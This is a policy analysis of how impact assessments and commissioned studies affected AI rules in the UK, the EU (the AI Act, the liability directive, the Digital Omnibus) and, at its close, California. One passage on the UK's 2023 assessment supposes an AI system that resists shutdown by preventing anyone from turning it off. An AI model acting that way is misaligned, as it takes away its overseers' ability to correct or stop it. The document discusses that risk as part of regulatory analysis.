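Officials put no money value on the costs or benefits of any option and recommended none of them. They said the evidence and the international context were changing quickly, and called this treatment "proportionate in this fast-developing policy area". Any future bill would come with a full assessment. In December 2024 the same government had judged that existing law did not meet its objectives and that option 3 was the best remedy, but after fifteen months of further work it no longer had a preferred option. The Regulatory Policy Committee had reviewed the earlier options assessment, but the Act did not require it to review the new one.

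The document contains many figures, but most measure the size of industries. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024. The AI sector contributed about £12 billion, which could grow to between £20 billion and £90 billion by 2030. Officials could not use these totals to estimate a rule's cost or benefit without knowing how much of the growth depended on copyright law, and they concluded that they did not know.

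Officials knew of no company training a frontier model in a British data centre, and they thought copyright law was probably one of the barriers, along with energy costs and the supply of computing power. But only about 1 percent of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that legal risks related to copyright were stopping or delaying their use of AI. This evidence suggests that copyright law affects where companies train large models much more than whether British firms use them. Since the government expected most of the economic gain to come from use, it could at least have given a rough range for the value of a copyright exception.

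The treatment of transparency was more awkward given what Parliament had been arguing about, because none of the four options was a disclosure duty alone. Officials discussed disclosure mainly under option 1, which combined it with compulsory licensing of models trained overseas, and the heaviest costs they described came from the licensing. They concluded that developers could probably produce high-level summaries of their training data with existing techniques, but that listing every copyright work might be impossible. Very strict disclosure duties could lead some companies to withhold models from Britain, though officials noted that the EU's transparency requirements had not had this effect. The Act allowed them to assess alternatives, including a disclosure duty by itself, but they kept to the original four because, they said, other ideas needed more development first.

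The companion document, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contained the decisions. The consultation had drawn 11,520 responses, mostly from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many were based on template letters. Most respondents rejected the opt-out plan. Some AI developers and researchers disliked it too, because other countries offered them more freedom. The government dropped the plan as its preferred option and promised to gather more evidence, watch foreign courts and markets, and work with industry on best practice for transparency. It would not reform copyright until it was "confident" that the reforms would meet its objectives. It set no deadline for this, and it can decide for itself when the condition has been met.

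British law gives a special copyright to works that a computer generates without a human author. The government proposed to abolish this protection because there was no evidence that it was still valuable, although the government treated thin evidence as a reason to wait on every other part of the law.

### Who gained from the wait

Compared with what ministers first proposed, the delay benefited copyright owners. They kept their legal right to refuse permission, and ministers stopped backing the exception that would have weakened it. That exception would have loosened the law, so postponing it kept the stricter rule in place, whereas a study that postpones a rule usually seems to favour the industry the rule would have bound.

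The same owners are worse off than they would have been under Kidron's amendment. They can still refuse to let their work be used in AI training, but many cannot tell whether anyone has ignored that right. In one artists' survey that the UK government cited, 22 percent of respondents had identified their work in AI training and 63 percent were unsure. Litigation is expensive, and most announced licensing deals are with large publishers and media groups. A freelance illustrator therefore gains much less from the existing law than a newspaper does, and would have gained more from disclosure.

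Large American developers lost little. They train their models in countries where they can argue that the law already allows it, and they avoided a British disclosure duty. Small British developers fared worse, because training or adapting a model in Britain on unlicensed material remains legally risky and they are less able than multinationals to move the work abroad. Ministers also benefited, because promising a study got their bill through and later gave them a respectable way to abandon a plan that most respondents had rejected.

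### Whether the study replaced a copyright rule

The first condition for substitution is an active proposal with some chance of success. The Lords repeatedly voted for Kidron's amendment, but the government used its large Commons majority to defeat it each time. Peers had unusual leverage because the bill had started in the Lords. The Parliament Acts, which normally let the Commons override the Lords after a delay, do not cover such bills, so the Lords could in principle have insisted on the amendment until the whole bill fell. But few peers wanted to lose the bill's other provisions, and the government could guess this. The amendment was therefore unlikely to become law as written, though it had some chance of producing a real concession.

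The sequence of votes and amendments leaves little doubt that the second condition is met, namely that somebody put a study in the proposal's place. Ministers offered the assessment and the report while resisting the disclosure duty, and when peers held out, they improved the offer by shortening the deadline.

The third condition takes time to assess. Fewer than nine months passed between the publication of the two documents and the start of December 2026, so even a government that had decided in March to legislate on transparency might only just have introduced a bill. The UK government instead chose best practice and further monitoring, which it said would inform "any future potential legislation".

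This is the closest British case to substitution, but it is still a doubtful example. The Commons would probably have rejected the disclosure duty even without a study, in which case sections 135 and 136 were only a concession to the duty's supporters. But if ministers had had no study to offer, they might have had to give the Lords a limited power to make disclosure rules, which would have been worth more to copyright owners. The voting record isn't enough to determine which would have happened.

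The opt-out exception is easier to classify. Ministers had proposed it, they controlled the Commons, and they gave it up after the consultation and the two studies. In the report, the UK government cited the strong views of respondents, the gaps in the evidence, and the pace of change in AI and abroad. Hostility to the exception had been obvious since early 2025, so the assessment probably confirmed a retreat that had already begun for political reasons. If the assessment had any effect of its own, it helped stop a change that ministers could not show to be beneficial, which is what an impact assessment is supposed to do.

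### The 2023 assessment of AI regulation

The government has published one full set of estimates for regulating AI in general, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). Rishi Sunak's Conservative government issued it in March 2023 with a white paper on its "pro-innovation" approach. The assessment compared doing nothing with three alternatives. Under option 1, existing regulators would apply a set of principles voluntarily. Under option 2, which the department preferred, Parliament would give those regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, and a new central team would support them. Under option 3, Britain would create an AI regulator and copy the requirements of the EU's draft AI Act.

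| Option | Costs (£m) | Monetised benefits (£m) | Net present value (£m) | Reduction in AI risks and harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| 2. Duty on existing regulators | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| 3. New regulator, EU-style rules | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

The money figures cover ten years, in 2019 prices and at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. All three options have an estimated net loss, and the preferred one, option 2, loses twice as much as the voluntary one for the same monetised benefit. On these figures alone, ministers would have done nothing. They chose option 2 because of benefits that the table describes but does not value in money. The figures did, however, make EU-style regulation look far too expensive, with an estimated loss of £7.5 billion.

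Most of that sum is unrelated to the companies that build frontier models. Compliance accounts for £6.7 billion of it. In the department's example for 2023, firms that develop AI would have paid £48.8 million to comply with option 3, and firms in the rest of the economy that merely use AI would have paid £512.8 million. Officials reached the second figure by assuming that 40 percent of several hundred thousand businesses would have to act. They marked that percentage red in their list of assumptions and commented, "No evidence to support this estimate". They made the same comment about the share of AI developers that would act under each option, and about the assumption that options 1 and 2 would cost a business a tenth as much as the EU's rules. None of the options was a law confined to a handful of frontier developers, and these estimates are of very little use for working out what one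 would cost.

The benefits rest on even less. The only one that officials expressed in money was extra profit for AI companies if regulation made customers trust them more. For options 1 and 2, the main part of the calculation for 2023 was

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

The first number is experts' guess at the gain in trust on a five-point scale. The second is the share of consumers' perceived risk that regulation could affect. The third links perceived risk to the intention to buy, and comes from research on online shopping. The last two are the AI sector's revenue and its profit margin. A second, much smaller sum covered the effect of trust on data sharing. The total includes no value for any injury, fraud or disaster that regulation might prevent.

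In a case study, officials estimated the benefit of reducing one harm, workplace discrimination. They began with an estimate that it costs the economy £127 billion, then assumed that AI was responsible for 1 percent of that and that regulation would cut the chance of a discriminatory outcome by a tenth. This gave a benefit of roughly £100 million. They left it out of the totals, where it would have nearly quadrupled the monetised benefits of the preferred option.

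The impact assessment devotes four paragraphs to catastrophic risk. The department described artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could do anything that requires human-level intelligence, as a possible source of existential harm, which it defined as extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It said that somebody might program an AI system to do something devastating, or that a system with a beneficial goal might pursue it by destructive means, such as preventing anyone from turning it off. It concluded that building up the capacity to regulate these risks would be "prudent and sensible". This was unusually frank for an official economic document in early 2023. But officials assigned the risk no probability or cost, and they did no break-even analysis. If a catastrophe cost £1 trillion, the preferred option would offset its net cost by making the event about 0.035 percentage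 points less likely over the decade. The EU-style option would need a reduction of about 0.75 points. Both figures are open to dispute, but including such estimates would have let ministers debate them.

When officials used their high estimate of how many businesses would have to act, the cost of option 3 rose sharply, and they took this uncertainty as a reason to reject it. They knew far less about the harms, but did not treat that uncertainty as a reason for more protection.

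The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also cited the need for analysis as a reason to wait. It accepted that its preferred option would leave a gap between a new risk appearing and a law to deal with it. It judged the gap acceptable because Parliament could legislate quickly by international standards, and because rigid requirements would be inappropriate until officials had carried out "a more thorough analysis" of AI risks and existing law. Elsewhere in the same document, it noted that AI use was growing fast and that the consequences of delay would probably grow too. The framework would start without a legal duty on regulators, and ministers would drop the duty altogether if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

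### The bill that did not appear

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these companies, but its list of bills did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would turn developers' voluntary agreements on testing into legal obligations and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The institute, which the previous government had set up in 2023 to test frontier models, later became the AI Security Institute.

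In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill while they tried to align themselves with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. Parliament began a new session with the King's Speech of 2026, but Keir Starmer's government never published a frontier AI bill, and by the autumn Andy Burnham was Prime Minister.

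Pressure for legislation grew that autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called existing law "patchy and confused" and called for immediate action, though it dealt mostly with discrimination, privacy and redress. By October, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), ministers were struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks to address.

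The most detailed demand came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This cross-party committee of MPs found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Ministers had not defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable, and had neither a statutory right of access to models nor the power to restrict or halt a deployment. Developers did not have to have their safety claims independently verified, produce evidence of safety before release, or report incidents. The committee also wanted tighter control of training and of companies' internal use of unreleased models. It asked for stronger safeguards on irreversible releases, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters and cannot recall them, and for better provisions on liability and whistleblowers.

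The committee thought highly of the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, so it may not see a model before release, and a company that disagrees with it about a risk may not act. The MPs called for targeted rules and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and wanted the government to explain how new and existing laws would fit together.

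Burnham took up some of these ideas at a hearing on 30 November. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, was one of the questioners and published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and the use of AI for good. Two of these closely match gaps that the committee had identified. But he offered them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", and said Britain would lead that conversation during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

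Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a national law to slow frontier AI. He was speaking after a week of warnings from Burnham and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He gave two reasons in the interview, which *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quoted at more length. He said a British law would be "counterproductive" if it led companies to withhold their frontier models. He also said no country could deal with the problem by legislating alone, because companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and later in China.

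### Why ministers held back

Ministers never cited an unfavourable impact assessment in their public explanations. British departments often send their assessments to the scrutiny body late, but no assessment appeared for this bill, so lateness can't explain what happened to it. The 2023 estimates did not stop Labour from promising the bill sixteen months later. Officials may have written a discouraging draft assessment that nobody outside government has seen, but without evidence of one, the political explanations fit the dates better.

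The change of government in Washington is the most plausible reason for the first postponement. The copyright dispute may have contributed to the second. Ministers had decided to cover frontier safety and copyright in one bill, which they could hardly finish before March 2026, when the law required them to publish their copyright studies. Those studies then contained no settled policy to put in the bill. The mandated studies on copyright may therefore have helped delay legislation on frontier safety, but the evidence is circumstantial, and ministers could have separated the two subjects at any time.

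Disagreement about the dangers of AI must have made delay easier, since ministers who wanted to wait could find an expert to support them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disputes about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

Reynolds's argument about access has received too little scrutiny. The best official evidence on it is in the copyright assessment, where the UK government gave one example of a company holding back a model because of regulation. In 2024 Meta cancelled the European release of a Llama model, citing the unpredictability of European rules. The government also cited a survey in which six in ten technology start-ups and small firms in the EU and Britain reported delays in getting access to frontier models. But it acknowledged that developers had not withdrawn from the EU over transparency requirements. Delays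 therefore seem a real possibility, and permanent loss of access seems less likely. Much would depend on what the law required. A company might well avoid a country that could order it to stop a release, but it seems much less likely to give up the British market over a duty to report serious incidents or a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers.

Reynolds was right that Britain alone could not slow AI development in California or Shenzhen. The committee made a similar point about the limits of British jurisdiction and still recommended legislation. Parliament can attach conditions to the sale of a model in Britain wherever the company trained it, as one of the copyright options would have done. Some frontier developers also employ staff in Britain, and a duty to protect whistleblowers would cover them directly. International agreement would achieve more than these measures, but ministers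 could fill the gaps in domestic law while they negotiated.

### Whether a study replaced the frontier bill

The frontier bill meets the first condition for substitution more easily than Kidron's amendment did, because the government had promised the bill in a manifesto and a King's Speech and had the votes to pass it. The second condition is harder to meet, because no minister withdrew the bill in exchange for a report and no statute ordered one. Ministers postponed the bill, expanded it, and then argued against the UK acting alone.

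There is some case for seeing the AI Security Institute as the substitute for legislation, because it let governments respond to frontier AI by studying it, and its voluntary access to models made the lack of legal powers less embarrassing. But Kyle planned in 2024 to put the institute on a legal footing in the same bill that would bind developers. The institute's letter of November 2026 also strengthened the case for intervention, and ministers who declined to legislate after receiving it were not waiting for the institute to report.

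The Conservatives' 2023 plan comes a little closer to replacing legislation with study. They favoured a legal duty on regulators but postponed it, proposing to monitor the voluntary framework before deciding whether the duty was needed. They lost office before deciding. The duty would have placed no new obligations on developers, so monitoring displaced only a modest measure.

Having no assessment may have helped Reynolds more than a negative one would have. His department proposed no bill, so its officials never had to estimate publicly how likely companies were to withhold their models, or which duties would lead them to do so.

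## How did impact assessment shape the EU's AI rules, and was it skipped when they were loosened?

Unlike Britain, the EU passed a general law on AI, even though the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected the first draft of the supporting impact assessment. Before the law passed, the European Parliament and the Council added the only EU duties aimed at frontier AI, and nobody appears to have assessed the impact of those duties. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone and relax parts of the law without a formal impact assessment.

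### The options in 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) sets out five options. Option 1 was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, and option 2 would have regulated specific uses one at a time. Option 3 would have set mandatory requirements for high-risk applications in every sector, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission preferred option 3+, which added voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI applications. Option 4 would have applied the mandatory requirements to all AI.

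The Commission had largely settled on this design before it compared the options. It had already suggested compulsory requirements for high-risk AI in a February 2020 white paper, and it carried the same requirements into the assessment. Responses to its online survey gave it little reason to reconsider, since only 3 percent of respondents thought existing law was sufficient.

The cost estimates helped the European Commission defend limiting the rules to high-risk systems. Compliance would cost up to €500 million by 2025 with that limit, and about €3 billion if the rules covered all AI systems. But officials described the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "not quantifiable", so they could use the estimates to identify the cheapest option but not the best one.

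### What the board objected to

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021) contains two opinions. The board discussed the draft assessment on 16 December 2020 and rejected it. It found that officials had concentrated on the legal form of each option and written too little about its content. They had not justified the choice of four prohibited practices, or explained how anyone could reliably identify a high-risk system when AI is complex and keeps changing. The board also asked what the Act would cover and what would be left to separate liability rules, and whether the Act's fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market.

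Officials resubmitted the assessment in February 2021. They now described each option in detail and listed the alternatives they had rejected, including a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places. They explained how they had chosen the high-risk uses, starting from a pool that included 132 examples collected by the International Organization for Standardization. They also promised a separate impact assessment for any later change to the list.

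The board gave a positive opinion on 22 March but complained that officials had not shown where their cost figures came from or why these differed from those in the Commission's supporting study.

The rejection delayed the AI Act by about three months, while Parliament and the Council later spent more than three years on it. There is no sign that the board weakened the proposal. The rejected draft and the published text both contained four prohibitions. The board mainly got the Commission to better explain choices it had already made, which helped the legislators who then had to argue about them.

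### Two figures for the same cost

A think tank and two consultancies wrote the supporting study, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). DataGuidance's *EU*, a news item on the study, gave the study's headline estimate as 17 percent of total AI investment costs. The Commission's own estimate was 4 to 5 percent. Both estimates start from the same five costs for an average AI system, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop.

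| Requirement | Cost per system | Treatment by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Counted, less about a third |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Counted, less about a third |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted, less about a third |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out for firms that follow normal practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out of developers' costs because users bear it |

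The five costs add up to €29,277, or 17 percent of €170,000. The study almost certainly reached its figure this way. The Commission dropped the two largest costs and assumed that companies would do about a third of the remaining work anyway. That left €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

The Commission's position on accuracy was reasonable, since a company has to check that its product works whether or not the law requires it. Its treatment of human oversight is harder to defend. It reported this cost separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, but left it out of the EU-wide total, although it is still a cost when the customer pays it.

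Critics thought even the study's figure might be too low for small firms. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, predicted significant costs for consumers as well as businesses. The German MEP Axel Voss calculated that a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent would lose 40 percent of its profits to the cost of a quality management system (Voss (2022)). That implies a cost of €400,000, about sixty times the Commission's estimate per system.

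The gap depends mostly on whether the firm already has such a system. The Commission assumed that companies facing an outside audit would have one. That is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but a young company selling recruitment software may well have to build one from scratch. Voss also suspected that more systems would count as high-risk than the 5 to 15 percent the Commission estimated.

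The critics were at least partly right. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that several of its 2021 estimates might have been too low. By then the AI Act had been in place for more than a year, so the disputed estimates had not kept it from becoming law.

### The duties nobody assessed

The 2021 options attached duties to AI systems rather than to general-purpose models themselves, and in the preferred option these duties depended on the system's intended use. A developer could therefore release a very capable model without meeting the high-risk requirements if it did not sell the model for a high-risk use. Catastrophic risk hardly came up. In the consultation summary, officials mentioned "external threats to humanity" in a footnote, with a count of two.

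ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the Act. In December 2022, the Council proposed that the Commission decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. Parliament wanted duties in the law itself, and it largely won. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), lawmakers added a parallel regime for these models in response to ChatGPT and similar systems.

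Negotiators were still exchanging drafts of the definitions days before they reached a deal in December 2023. Hacker (2023), a law professor commenting as the deal was announced, described minimum transparency and copyright standards for all general-purpose AI models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluating safety and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

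No EU institution appears to have published an impact assessment of these duties, before or after the deal. Skipping the analysis saved time. Negotiators agreed on the duties about a year after ChatGPT's release, and the duties began to apply in August 2025. If the Council's first position had survived, the EU might still have no binding rules for frontier models.

The high-risk requirements had been through two rounds of impact assessment, and they had still not taken effect when the Commission proposed to postpone them. They took longer than the duties on general-purpose models because companies needed technical standards to comply with them and 27 governments had to appoint authorities to enforce them, not because they had been assessed. The duties on general-purpose models bind far fewer companies, and a single EU office supervises them.

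It is harder to judge how the haste affected quality. Meyers and colleagues consider training compute a poor measure of risk, because developers can now make small models very capable through techniques such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They also point out that developers of models below the systemic-risk level have no duty to monitor them after release or report serious incidents. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in looser rules, supported the project behind their paper. Even so, a proper assessment would have had to address these objections, and would have compared the compute threshold with alternatives such as capability tests.

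An assessment in 2023 might not have found anything better than the threshold, since reliable capability tests hardly existed. The negotiators gave the Commission power to update the threshold, which partly makes up for choosing it quickly. The EU's AI Office also oversaw the drafting of a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Much of the analysis that normally precedes a law was therefore done afterward.

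### The end of the AI Liability Directive

The board had asked in 2020 how the AI Act would fit with rules on liability. The Commission answered that it would deal with liability in separate legislation, and in September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive. People harmed by an AI system may find it very difficult to prove who was at fault, because outsiders cannot see how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm.

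The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a positive opinion with reservations. The board found no real difference between two of the three options, one of which only added a future review. Officials had also left out the European Parliament's idea of completely reversing the burden of proof, which would have required companies to show they were not at fault.

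Officials estimated that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market by making the law clearer and consumers more willing to buy. They expected insurance premiums to rise by only €5 million to €16 million a year. But their estimate of the benefit assumed a 5 percent gain in the affected part of the market, which they had extrapolated from a study of six products, including robotic lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners. That study had not modelled the options the Commission was considering. The board observed that businesses did not seem to expect the benefits.

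Parliament later commissioned its own complementary impact assessment, which its research service published in September 2024. The study criticised the Commission for not properly examining strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. It recommended a broader law that would cover both software in general and general-purpose AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

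The dates suggest that politics ended the proposal. The complementary study came out two years after the proposal and less than five months before the announcement, and Parliament had spent most of the intervening time on the AI Act and on revising general product liability law. The study also argued for a stronger measure, so nobody could have cited it as a reason to drop the proposal. There were signs of trouble from the beginning, in 2022, when the Regulatory Scrutiny Board noted that businesses were less favourable to the proposal than other groups and that member governments had declined to take part in the targeted consultations.

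The Commission did not order a study to replace the withdrawn liability directive, though it offered to consider another proposal or a different approach. Poor analysis may have contributed a little to the withdrawal, since Parliament might not have needed a second assessment if the one in 2022 had been fuller. The withdrawal also affected the AI Act's own assessment. In 2021 the Commission had left liability out of all five options because separate rules would cover it, and it did not reassess the Act when it gave up on those rules. Victims still have the revised product liability law, which now covers software.

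### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were behind schedule. Under the proposal, the duties would start once standards or similar tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

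There was a good case for some delay, since companies would otherwise have had to meet requirements whose technical details were unfinished. But the proposal would also have removed some duties. Companies would no longer have had to ensure that their staff understood the AI they used, a duty known as AI literacy. Providers would no longer have had to register systems that they judged exempt from the high-risk rules for doing only narrow or procedural tasks.

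The European Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), saying that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no alternative options to meaningfully compare. It instead published a staff working document that explained the changes, summarised stakeholders' views and estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million. The document relied on the 2021 assessment in many places. The Commission had also held several consultations, including a four-week call for evidence that drew 513 responses.

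The first reason is fair for some changes, such as letting testing bodies file one application instead of two. It does not apply to ending registration, which would have left authorities without a list of the companies that had exempted themselves. The EU's data protection authorities opposed that change. In April 2026, a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) listed five unsettled "political issues", including which authority should supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

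The claim that there were no options to compare is even weaker. According to Niestadt, telecoms companies wanted the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were ready, while another industry group wanted fixed dates. Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay itself. Impact assessments exist to compare such alternatives, and the Commission's own guidance calls for one when it has a choice between policy options.

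Critics made much the same complaint about the wider digital package. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes substantive changes that the Commission presented as technical and did not properly assess. I-Com (2026), an Italian think tank, argued in a background paper that the effects on business and fundamental rights were large enough to require a full assessment. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were too timid. She considers the AI Act excessive and thinks the EU mostly gained time without fixing it. A full assessment might have helped her case too, because it would have had to consider deeper cuts.

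Niestadt reports that officials counted savings of up to €204 million a year from postponing the high-risk duties and about €223 million from ending the literacy duty. The Commission recorded no loss of protection against these savings. It did not expect the proposal to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements themselves would stay the same. But requirements protect people only once they apply, so if the high-risk rules prevent any discrimination or injury, a delay of up to sixteen months allows some of it to happen. The loss might have been small, given that the standards were missing, but officials did not try to estimate it.

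Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the original deadline. In a September 2025 resolution, it had urged the Commission to prepare impact assessments for all legislative proposals, but it did not delay this one for lack of an assessment. A full assessment probably could not have been finished before the high-risk duties were due to begin. But the Commission could have postponed those duties in a short emergency measure and taken more time to assess the other changes.

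Parliament and the Council changed much of the Commission's proposal. The adopted text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, so the largest item in the Commission's estimate of savings no longer applies. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that negotiators kept the existing strict necessity test for using sensitive personal data to correct bias. They also loosened the Act further by exempting machinery from overlapping requirements.

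Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers general systems whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions. The Commission had not proposed the ban, so its staff document did not assess it. The ban may matter more to frontier developers than anything the omnibus relaxed, because the omnibus left their main duties in place and image generators now need safeguards against such misuse.

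### The Ombudsman's three cases

Six days after the Commission published the AI omnibus, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in its skipping of impact assessments. Her inquiry covered three other cases: an earlier omnibus on companies' duties to check their supply chains, proposals against migrant smuggling, and a relaxation of environmental conditions for farmers. The Commission had claimed urgency in all three, but it did not use that argument to justify skipping an assessment of the AI omnibus.

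Officials in a hurry can skip most of the process. The Commission proposed the farming changes in March 2024, and they became law in May. The complainants told the European Ombudsman that the Commission published the document meant to replace an impact assessment seven months later. For the supply-chain omnibus, Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

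According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), the Commission maintained that all three cases had been objectively urgent. It agreed to record and explain future exemptions and to consider clearer criteria for urgency. The Ombudsman closed the cases on 23 June 2026, a week after Parliament's vote on the AI omnibus. She welcomed the tone of the Commission's reply but was not convinced by its content. The three-month deadline for publishing substitute documents would still have been too late for the farming law, which passed in two months. She also feared that urgent lawmaking could become the norm, since almost any priority can create a "political context" that seems to call for speed.

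The Commission handled the AI omnibus better than the farming proposal in at least one respect, because the staff document accompanied the proposal and legislators could use it. The complainants had asked how the Commission could rely on an old assessment of the supply-chain law while claiming that circumstances had changed enough to require amending the law. A similar question applies to the AI omnibus, which relied on the 2021 assessment even though the Commission now thought several of that assessment's cost estimates were too low.

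### An industrial policy that failed twice

The AI omnibus went through without review by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, but the board did review the Cloud and AI Development Act, a plan to support European technology companies. The act is meant to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, partly by steering public contracts towards "sovereign" cloud services. The board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains three opinions, and the first two are negative.

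In January 2026 the board found that officials had not established why European cloud companies were losing market share or clearly defined a sovereign service. It called their benefit-to-cost ratios "not plausible". When officials tried again in February, the board replied that some of their assumptions, such as how much market share European firms would gain, were arbitrary and seemed to drive the results. It also thought they had neglected the cost of moving public bodies to new suppliers.

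A second rejection is normally final, but officials submitted a third version on 30 April and received a positive opinion. The board still wanted to know why officials had set the threshold for excessive dependence at 50 percent. The Commission sent the proposal to national parliaments at the start of June. The two rejections had delayed the proposal by about four months.

The board was therefore at least as hard on this plan as on the AI Act, even though the Commission's leadership wanted the plan and it had prominent support. In both cases the board objected to vague options and poorly explained numbers, so its objections to the AI Act are not evidence of a bias against safety rules.

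### Whether new duties face stricter scrutiny

The record on AI looks less clearly lopsided when it includes what Parliament and the Council added as well as what the Commission proposed.

| Measure | Main effect | Impact assessment | Board's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (proposed 2021) | New duties | Yes | Negative, then positive |
| AI Liability Directive (proposed 2022) | New rights for victims | Yes | Positive with reservations |
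| Duties on general-purpose models (added 2023) | New duties | None found | None |
| Digital Omnibus on AI (proposed 2025) | Later and lighter duties | Staff document only | None |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed 2026) | Industrial policy | Yes | Negative twice, then positive |
| Ban on sexual deepfake systems (added 2026) | New prohibition | None found | None |

Procedural scrutiny of the Commission's own AI proposals has been stricter for new duties than for the removal of existing ones. The two proposals that created new duties or rights had to satisfy the board, while the one that mainly loosened existing duties did not. The Commission was preparing the Cloud and AI Development Act for the board in the same months that it published the omnibus, so a change in political mood over time does not fully explain the difference.

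But this rests on a single case of loosening. The omnibus amended an existing law, while the other three proposals would have created new ones, and the Commission may demand less analysis for amendments. Two of the Ombudsman's cases relaxed duties on business, but the proposals on migrant smuggling strengthened the law and had no assessment either. A fair test would need small amendments that add duties and large repeals that remove them, and AI policy has too few of either to run one.

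The most important duties on frontier AI were not assessed because legislators added them after the Commission had finished its work. The same happened with the ban on sexual deepfake systems and the exemption for machinery. Whether a change to AI rules is assessed seems to depend at least as much on the stage at which it is proposed as on whether it tightens or loosens them.

The Commission's cost-benefit calculations are firmer evidence of unequal treatment. In 2021 it could not put a value on the harm that the high-risk rules would prevent, but it listed preventing it as a benefit and went ahead. In 2025 it still had no value for that harm, and it counted the savings from postponing the rules as though the delay would harm no one.

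## What have studies and cost estimates done to AI rules in the United States?

California provides the clearest case so far of a study that led to a law on frontier AI. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill and asked experts to study the subject, and exactly a year later he signed a weaker one. The state's privacy agency had to estimate the cost of its rules on automated decisions, and it scaled them back before adopting them. The federal government has ordered many studies but has no lasting rule for frontier developers. In June 2026, though, it forced one developer to withdraw two models, apparently without first publishing a cost-benefit analysis.

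### A veto and a study on the same day

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses in late August. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care against "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

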